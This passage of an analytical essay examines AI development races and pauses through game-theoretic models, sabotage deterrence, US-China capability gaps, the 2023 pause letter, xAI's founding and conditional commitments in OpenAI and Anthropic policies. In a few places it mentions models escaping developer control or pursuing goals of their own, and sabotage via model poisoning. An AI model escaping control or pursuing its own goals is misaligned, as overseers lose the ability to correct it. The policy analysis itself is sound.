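If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*D*/*u*)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 in capability relative to that rival, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and wins causes no catastrophe.

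Let *Q* be the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice. Comparing the expected payoffs of the two options gives two conditions. If the rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/*u*)) × *Q* − 1.

If the rival races, the condition is

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (exp(0.15/*u*) − 1) × *Q* − 1.

Both thresholds rise with *Q*, because a state that would probably lose has more to gain from extra speed. They also rise with *W*, because losing is worse when *W* is higher.

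For example, let *W* be 1, *u* be 0.1 and *D* be 0.2. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins 88 per cent of the time. The table shows how high *C* must be for each state to pause.

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontrunner pauses** | at any cost | above 1.35 |
| **Laggard pauses** | above 3.56 | above 16.4 |

When *C* is below 1.35, both states race. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races (Subversion). Above 3.56, both pause out of self-interest, even without a treaty.

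Suppose *C* is 2 and the laggard exploits the frontrunner's pause. The laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent, but the frontrunner's expected payoff is still higher than if it had raced (0.51 instead of 0.45), because the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent to under 6. So a leader can have a selfish reason to pause even if it is certain its rival will exploit the pause.

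If the two states are level, both have the same thresholds, 1.59 if the rival pauses and 8.86 if it races. When the cost is between those values, they are in an assurance game, in which each does best by doing what the other does. At a cost of 5, for instance, two level states need to trust each other to pause, whereas a laggard 0.2 behind can count on the frontrunner to pause and does best by pausing too.

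A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes a pause easier. In the example with a gap of 0.2, lowering the prize *W* to 0.7 reduces the laggard's threshold for joining a pause from 3.56 to 2.19. Raising the uncertainty *u* to 0.2 instead reduces it to 1.57.

But in this model, even if both states pause, one of them still wins the race safely, and each has the same chance of winning as if both had raced. A real moratorium would at least delay that win, so the model probably overstates how attractive a joint pause is to the frontrunner. Each state also chooses only once, so the laggard can't wait to see whether the frontrunner has really stopped, and the frontrunner can't resume if the laggard keeps racing.

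The result also depends on what governments believe *C* to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence doesn't show whether a government would put *C* at 1 or at 10. The researchers also accept that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium.

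### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state may also threaten to wreck a rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals respond with preventive sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks of increasing severity, from cyberattacks and poisoning models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

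The threat of sabotage makes it less attractive to race while others hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, racing alone earns 4 and pausing together earns 3. If successful sabotage leaves the racer with 0, pausing is the better response to a rival's pause when sabotage has more than a 25 per cent chance of success. Neither side has to trust the other's intentions, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that mutual deterrence slows both sides down.

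The main objection is that a state can't punish a rival for progress it doesn't detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres, which are the easiest things to watch, are unreliable signs of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 with R1, a model that owed much to better algorithms. Progress could also come too quickly for spies to report, or be spread over many laboratories. Spying to monitor a rival's progress is also hard to distinguish from spying to steal its methods.

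A state could therefore miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. The second error could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival is close to a breakthrough in 1 month out of 20, and that spies raise the alarm in 90 per cent of those months and in 10 per cent of the other months. About two in three alarms would then be false.

Better defences could make the stand-off more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, adds that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage may fail to hold back a rival's progress.

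In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeat that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage rivals anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn this temptation into deterrence. If that's right, a poor view of rivals' progress is dangerous whether or not governments adopt deterrence as a doctrine.

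### What carries over to companies

Stafford and colleagues' result about laggards requires only a competitor that fears losing and has a product good enough to gamble on, so it could apply to companies. They mention Facebook's owner, Meta, which they say knowingly used algorithms that promoted anger-provoking content in order to protect a shrinking market share. A company that is behind might rush out a model whether or not the leader pauses.

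The results on luck and information should also apply to companies. Companies are closer than armies to the case of public knowledge because they sell access to their models, which anyone can then test. Their unreleased models remain private, though. But Emery-Xu and colleagues treat each side's capability as fixed, because states can't greatly enlarge their military budgets during a brief race. A company can raise money or hire a competitor's researchers within months, so it has more ways to use a rival's pause than the states in the model.

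Roussel and colleagues' formulas would also work for two companies, but the numbers would differ. A company may count a catastrophe as a smaller loss than a state responsible for a whole population would, because the company could never pay for all the damage. In the example with a gap of 0.2, a laggard that puts *C* at 5 joins the pause, and one that puts it at 2 races. But a company that comes second can still have a good business, while a state that comes second may fear for its security. If *W* is 0.5 instead of 1, the laggard's threshold for pausing falls to 1.28, so a company that puts *C* at 2 also pauses. The model therefore doesn't show whether companies would be more inclined to race than states.

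The threat of sabotage hardly applies between companies, because attacking a competitor's data centre is a crime. But companies in the same country, unlike rival states, have a government that can instead impose a pause on all of them and punish those that break it.

### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

A government can't do that to companies abroad, which is the basis of a common objection to any American pause. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued in October 2025 that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, a Chinese company whose chief executive had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

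The size of the advantage would depend on how far behind Chinese companies are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index. Using models released up to December 2025, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

A newer comparison, from May 2026, covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that since January the best of them had been four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed models. The highest-scoring open-weight model in its data was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, though this isn't strictly a comparison of countries. Kimi K2.6 was released in April and scored 151.6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4.

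The conversion into months is rough. Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gap equals about seven months rather than four. The scores are also uncertain, with ranges of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 suggests a closer race. It put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). But a gap of a few per cent can represent months of progress. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro are about 5 per cent apart on Epoch's index, which is more than six months of progress at the recent rate.

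Suppose American companies are four to seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company stopped improving its models, Chinese companies would catch up in four to seven months at their usual pace, or in about two and a half to five months if they worked 50% faster. A two-week pause would shrink the American lead by at most an eighth if Chinese companies kept to their usual pace.

These figures could be wrong in either direction. Followers can learn from the leader's products and publications, so Chinese companies might slow down without new American models to learn from. The scores also cover mostly released models, and companies in either country may have much stronger unreleased ones. Shortages of chips or money could matter more than the initial gap.

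The objection is weaker still when only one American company pauses. In Epoch's data from May 2026, the best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 157, also ahead of Kimi K2.6, though the margins of error overlap. If OpenAI alone had stopped then, its American competitors would probably have benefited first. The gap with China matters more for how long all the American companies could pause together.

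## 2022 to 2025: how companies reacted to rivals, and the proposed six-month pause

None of the leading AI companies announced a pause in its frontier training between 2022 and 2025, so there is no direct evidence from these years of how competitors would respond to one. But on several occasions a company feared that a rival was pulling ahead. In Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, firms work harder as the gap between them narrows, and the gap narrows whether the follower makes a breakthrough or the leader stops. How companies responded to breakthroughs is therefore some guide to how they would respond to a pause. It is only a rough guide, because a company that is afraid of losing its customers may move faster than one that sees a chance to win someone else's.

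### Three alarms

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google was treating it as an emergency. Citing a memo and an audio recording, Grant and Metz of the *New York Times* reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of numerous groups in response. Staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments would help develop and release new AI products until a conference expected the following May. Pichai also brought Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several meetings about AI, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*. The Decoder, a technology news site, later relayed reports that Google planned more than 20 AI products for 2023 and wanted generative AI in all its biggest services within months.

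The threat was mainly to advertising, because people have little reason to click on the advertisements beside search results if a chatbot answers their question. Google wasn't obviously behind in the underlying technology, and Android Authority noted that Google's own chatbot could rival ChatGPT but might also take business from its search engine. Google could already build this kind of product but was late to release one, so it mostly hurried the release. The transfer of Trust and Safety staff matters most for safety, but its effect is unclear. They may have left their usual checks undone, or they may have spent the time checking the new products.

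On 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that R1 was impressive for its price, that OpenAI would deliver much better models, and that "we will pull up some releases". BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) printed the post in full. The post is unusually direct evidence, because in it the head of a company discussed a competitor and said publicly that he would bring releases forward. But he didn't name the releases or give their original dates, so outsiders can't tell whether, or how far, he moved them. BGR guessed that he meant o3, a model OpenAI had already unveiled. If so, the company was hurrying the release of work that was largely done.

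Altman didn't claim that R1 was the better model. The Hill observed that he seemed less concerned than others, including President Trump, who called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for the American industry. In Epoch AI's index, Chinese models rank behind American ones throughout this period. OpenAI was investigating whether DeepSeek had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's, a technique called distillation. If it had, releasing stronger models sooner would also have given DeepSeek better material to learn from.

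The third alarm had a firmer basis in test results. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users* (Edwards, 2025) reported that it had outperformed ChatGPT on some industry benchmarks. Gemini had also gained 200 million users in three months. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He wanted a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) listed the aims as speed, reliability and personalisation. To free staff for this, he postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI had been counting on several of the delayed projects for revenue, as part of its plan to break even by 2030 (Fortune, 2025).

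OpenAI may not have been behind for long. Fortune (2025) reported on 2 December that Altman had promised in his memo to release a new reasoning model the following week. He said it beat Gemini 3 in internal evaluations, which outsiders couldn't check. A model that close to release must have been in development before Gemini 3 came out, so the memo can't be why OpenAI built it, although the worry behind the memo may have affected the release date. The clearest change was in what people worked on, and OpenAI put off revenue to make that change.

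These episodes show that a large AI company can redirect staff within days or weeks of a rival's success, but they don't show that any company started a larger training run or finished one sooner. That kind of acceleration would matter most if a rival stopped training. The sample is also biased, because reporters heard about these episodes when somebody leaked a memo or Altman posted about a competitor, and a company that ignored a rival's launch would have given them nothing to report.

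### Shorter safety tests

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for testing the safety of its models. *Investing.com*'s summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), cites eight people familiar with the matter, who said that testers had recently had only days, and fewer resources than before. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds, from the same report, that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester called the change "reckless".

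Both accounts link the shorter testing to competition, and City AM named Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals. Askell and colleagues had described the temptation to cut testing under competitive pressure in 2019. The evidence that testing became shorter is stronger than the evidence about why. The accounts describe a change over two years rather than a response to one rival's launch. An updated version of an existing model may also need less testing than a new one, and a developer can automate some of the tests.

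If competition was the reason companies shortened their testing, it also left them less room to speed up while rivals are paused. A company that has already cut testing from six months to one week can save only one more week by dropping the tests altogether, so most of any further speedup would have to come from elsewhere.

### The letter of March 2023

Two years before that report, a large group of researchers and business people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the companies couldn't arrange it quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

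The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. They did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. OpenAI had recently written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models, and the signatories replied, "That point is now."

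The letter had more than 1,100 signatories when it became news on 29 March, according to Fortune (2023), and 27,565 by 5 May. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Gillian Hadfield, who had written the 2019 cooperation paper with Askell and Brundage. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, also signed, but Altman and many other leading industry figures did not.

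No major laboratory announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. On the day the letter became news, the British government published an AI plan that it said would "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. The European Union was still negotiating its AI law.

Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later, he and many others who had not signed the letter signed a 22-word statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fortune (2023) noted that the statement was hardly more nuanced than the letter. However, the statement did not commit its signatories to stop anything.

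In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was "nowhere close" to GPT-5, and on 16 May he told the US Senate that it had no plans to start training it within the next six months. Both statements appear in The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). So, at least for GPT-5, OpenAI expected to do roughly what the signatories wanted without changing its plans. If it had announced the same schedule as a pause, its rivals would have seen a concession even though OpenAI had given up nothing.

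The limit would have affected other companies differently. Google was already working on Gemini, which The Decoder expected to be its most powerful system so far. Under the letter's terms, Google and any company further behind could have kept improving their models until they matched GPT-4. Even with full compliance, the leader would have waited while the others caught up. That is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and less so in Emery-Xu and colleagues' if luck plays a large part. The signatories hoped that shared safety protocols would make the race safer when it resumed, so the outcome would have depended on how much the companies could agree on in six months.

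They would also have had to agree on what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy. An inspector can in principle count computation before anyone knows how capable the finished model will be. But a company that found a more efficient method could have built a more powerful model than GPT-4 while staying under the limit.

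A 2026 letter signed by employees of frontier companies avoided some of these problems. The blogger Zvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's drafters chose the word "pacing" over "pause" and asked for groundwork for a later intervention rather than an immediate one.

### Would a pause have helped those who stayed out?

The most common objection was that someone else would carry on developing AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, rejected the proposal because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here". Pichai called it "sort of a collective action problem" and thought the organisers had probably meant the letter to start a conversation. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, said the idea was "not plausibly implementable". *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’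 to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) collects these reactions and also lists Bill Gates and the US senator Mike Rounds among the critics.

Hinton's objection is strong because it applies in an assurance game as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. So someone as worried about AI as Hinton was can prefer that everyone stop and still oppose a pause that would leave out an important competitor.

The organisers answered on 31 March in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), speaking for themselves and not for every signatory. They made three points in reply:

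- Six months is too short for other countries to catch up.
- Nobody "wins" by launching a powerful system that may be uncontrollable.
- The companies themselves would probably like a pause but feel pressure to keep going, and a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

The first point depends on how large the lead was. Epoch AI's later estimates of how far Chinese rivals trailed ranged from 4 to 14 months. At its usual pace, a rival could have closed a 4-month gap during the six-month pause, but not a 14-month one. The reply also applies better to foreign competitors than to domestic ones. An American company that refused to join might have been much closer to the lead than any Chinese company was, and the proposal had no way to stop it without government intervention.

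If the second point is right, racing alone is worth less to a company than pausing together, and the companies are in an assurance game. The third point depends on the second, because a public commitment helps only if the companies want to stop once others do. But getting *every* important company to stop is harder than getting one rival to stop. Suppose five companies are near the frontier, and a pause is worth joining only if all the others join. In the assurance game used earlier, each company needs to be at least 50 per cent sure that they will. If it thinks each of the other four is 80 per cent likely to pause, and that they decide independently, the chance that all four pause is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. To reach 50 per cent, it needs to be about 84 per cent sure of each one.

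The companies wouldn't really decide independently, because each would be watching the others, and that is an argument for announcing a pause jointly. If all five sign at the same moment, and each believes that the others will keep their word, none of them has to multiply the separate odds that each rival will pause. The organisers identified this advantage and could collect tens of thousands of signatures, but they couldn't supply the ones they needed, from a handful of chief executives.

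### Elon Musk and xAI

Critics of the letter could also point to Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, who signed its request for others to stop and then launched a competitor to OpenAI. Many people treat this as the clearest case of someone seeing a pause as an opportunity.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| **9 March** | X.AI Corporation is founded in Nevada, with Musk as director |
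| **22 March** | The Future of Life Institute publishes the letter |
| **By 15 April** | Reports describe an order for 10,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and the hiring of researchers from Google's DeepMind |
| **12 July** | Musk publicly launches xAI |
| **22 September** | A six-month pause starting on the letter's date would have ended |

The founding date comes from a state business filing, which eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* reported when it surfaced in April. The dates for the chips and hiring are less exact, because TechPowerUp's *Elon Musk AI-Powered Empire Expands Again, X.AI Startup Incorporated in Nevada* (2023) shows only that both had happened by 15 April. Either could have preceded the letter. It was also unclear whether the chips were for the new company. TechPowerUp suggested that X.AI might use some of them but expected Twitter, which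 Musk also owned, to need them for a chatbot.

Sources disagree about whether Musk signed the letter before or after founding his AI company. In their live coverage of his 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI for *The Verge*, Lopatto and Robertson (2026) wrote that he had signed it shortly before incorporating xAI. But according to the filing, the company was founded a week before the publication of a 16 March news article that the letter cites, so Musk must have signed the final text after founding the company. The organisers listed him as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter and did not mention X.AI, even in a copy of the letter that they produced on 5 May, after the filing had become public.

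In June 2023 Musk told a conference in France that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to put his view on record. NBC San Diego reported that on the day he launched xAI, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way". Two days later he described the company as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*).

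The less charitable reading is that Musk wanted OpenAI to wait while he caught up. At the 2026 trial, Altman's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk why he hadn't disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. When Musk's lawyers wanted to present testimony about the danger of human extinction, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told them it was "ironic" that he was building a company "in the exact same space", as Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues (2026) reported. She was pointing out an inconsistency and made no finding about why he had signed.

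Musk founded the company before the letter was published, so one version of his defence, that he founded it because the laboratories ignored the letter, can't be true. His own explanation is still possible. He may have decided early in March that nobody would stop, started the company for that reason, and signed the letter anyway. Registering a company also costs little and commits its owner to very little, so hiring researchers is stronger evidence that he meant to compete. He was doing that no later than about three weeks after the letter was published.

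He would not have broken the letter's terms by doing so. The signatories asked laboratories not to train systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a new company could spend six months hiring staff, installing chips and training smaller models without coming near that limit. For the same reason, his signature is weak evidence of his motives. Someone who sincerely believed in the danger would have signed, but so would an opportunist, because the pause would have restrained OpenAI long before it restrained xAI. A promise to keep xAI below GPT-4's level for as long as OpenAI held back would have been better evidence, because it would eventually have restricted xAI.

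The founding of xAI also doesn't count as acceleration in response to a pause, because OpenAI hadn't paused. If Musk was already planning the company when he signed the letter, he was carrying on as planned. Whether he would have exploited a pause depends on what xAI would have done differently if OpenAI had stopped, such as buying more chips or recruiting OpenAI's idle researchers. An opportunist would probably have acted as Musk did in 2023, but so would someone who was willing to stop if everyone else did and was sure that they wouldn't.

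## 2018 to July 2026: company promises that depend on what rivals do

The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted a public commitment from every important AI company. OpenAI had already published a promise about how it would treat a rival, and six months after the letter, Anthropic published its own policy on pausing. Both companies have since changed what they say they will do if a competitor moves faster or takes fewer precautions. These promises are not contracts with competitors, and each company can rewrite its own.

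### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. It made this promise because it was concerned about the last stage of AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It planned to agree the details with each project, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

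OpenAI's promise in its Charter doesn't cover a rival that pauses. It requires OpenAI to stop competing with a careful rival that presses on and nears success, but leaves OpenAI free to race a careless one. OpenAI itself judges which kind of rival it faces. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, so it clearly meant to compete until a careful rival neared success.

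The promise might not work if two companies both made it. Suppose each has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, which would typically trigger the other's promise to stop and help. Each could keep going by claiming that its rival isn't ahead. But if each believed the other was ahead, both would stop to help a project that had also stopped. To find out which was ahead, they would have to compare their most closely guarded work.

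OpenAI's later essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* cited the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives. By 2026 the status of the promise was unclear. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside, because its new statement of principles left the promise out, but a copy of the Charter from 24 June still contained it. Altman wrote in April that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. On that view, helping one leading project finish first looks like a mistake.

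### How rivals entered Anthropic's policy

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities.

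Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It aimed for the tests to give warning well before a model became dangerous, with a sixfold margin. If a model triggered a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training it. Training could resume once the safeguards were in place, or if a closer look showed that the test had been too cautious.

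This promise didn't depend on competitors. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it could relax its safeguards if, for example, society's defences against biological attacks improved, but not because other companies' models were already dangerous, as it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an extreme emergency in which a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would then consult governments and explain its decision publicly as far as possible. An ordinary competitor that kept training during Anthropic's pause would have fallen far short of this condition.

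Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep its existing models available to its partners during one. Doing so reduces what a company loses by pausing alone, which Askell and colleagues call its exposure. It also requires the company to give something up in advance, so it's better evidence of sincerity than a statement of willingness to pause.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, kept the duty to pause. If a model in pretraining matched the capabilities of one that needed stronger security than Anthropic had, training would stop until the security was ready. But a new footnote covered the case in which another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If that posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards",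 because it would add little to the risk. If it lowered them, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

In 13 months, Anthropic had gone from rejecting this excuse to reserving the right to use it. It left the footnote out of its list of that version's most notable changes. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still opened by describing a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

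### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI added a similar exception on 15 April 2025, in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI explained, "we may adjust our requirements". It said that it would first do four things:

- confirm rigorously that the risks had actually changed
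- acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment
- assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level

The exception drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it, according to Fortune (2025). *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses. The exception's wording supports part of that argument, because "may adjust" gives OpenAI a choice and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the four conditions.

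OpenAI's exception applied only after a rival's release, which outsiders can see. Anthropic could have invoked its exception when a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold, even if the rival's model was unreleased and Anthropic knew little about it. Neither company could have used its exception to lower its safeguards just because a rival with equivalent safeguards was moving faster. Neither company promised to respond in any way if a rival paused.

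Both exceptions also rest on the idea that once one dangerous system exists, another adds little risk. That is plausible for some kinds of misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it, so a second poorly guarded model matters little if it is no more capable than the first. The idea is much less plausible for accidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control, because each additional model could cause one. If five companies each run an independent 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6 per cent. The fifth company adds 1.8 percentage points of that, nearly as much as the 2 points it would add if it were the only one.

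### From Davos to a new policy

Hassabis and Amodei went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, when both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too. But Hassabis was asked whether he would *advocate* a pause, which he could do without stopping any work at Google DeepMind. The condition was also hard to meet, because "every competitor" includes OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese companies. If any one of them refused, neither man's statement would commit him to anything.

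A month later, on 24 February, Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. Until then, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, subject to the 2024 exception. The new version separates the measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the stricter measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors, which covers three situations.

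| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can do so |
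| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

In version 3.0, a model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The first two promises apply only to highly capable models.

Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless rival continues with a comparable model, even if another rival stops. The first promise would take effect only if *every* close rival stopped for long enough, because Anthropic might then be clearly ahead. A two-week pause would probably not trigger it, since the paused companies could still be close to building a comparable model. Even if the promise took effect, Anthropic could keep developing as long as it had a strong argument that the risk was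 contained. That is weaker than the pause Amodei had said he would prefer, in which Anthropic would stop because the others had.

The reference to a "significant lead" also limits how long a delay can last. Anthropic put no number on it, but if it were six months ahead and considered a lead of less than two months insignificant, it could stop for four months while its closest rival kept to its usual pace. If the rival worked 50 per cent faster, the limit would fall to about two months and three weeks. A rival could therefore cut the pause short by speeding up. It might also do so by exaggerating its progress, because the promise depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead.

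The promise may rarely apply. The leading American companies had such similar scores on Epoch AI's index in May 2026 that any of them would have struggled to find clear evidence that nobody else was about to catch up.

### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues had described in 2019. It wrote in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

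Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. The danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended. Evidence this uncertain was unlikely to persuade competitors or governments to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

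Finally, Anthropic doubted that a company could meet the strictest standards alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The report called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

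This last reason is strong but limited. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stay paused indefinitely if it couldn't meet a standard alone, unless a careless rival gave it grounds to use the 2024 exception. But in its argument about rivals, Anthropic assumes that they would carry on regardless, and its own account contains some evidence that one company's commitments can influence others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the policy's first version, and some companies later installed filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. This doesn't show that they would have followed Anthropic into a pause, though, because publishing a framework is a far smaller sacrifice than pausing.

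Firstpost described the old promise as one of Anthropic's "cornerstone safety pledges". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund called the new version the policy's most significant update yet. The case against the change starts with the 2023 footnote, in which Anthropic considered that rivals' models might be dangerous and said this would not justify lowering its own standards.

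The timing also invites suspicion. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new version took effect, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explain how it had dealt with them. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels. That is more honest than breaking a promise after reaching them, but competitors can't put much trust in a commitment that a company may revise just before it becomes hard to keep.

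In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its *Responsible Scaling Policy* didn't require it. The July 2026 version of the policy goes slightly further, stating that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. A rival deciding whether to stop would still not know whether Anthropic would follow.

### When each company waits for the other

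A conditional promise can be a company's best strategy, even though it looks weak. This is the case with the payoffs of the assurance game used earlier, if we assume for now that a company can see its rival's choice before making its own.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
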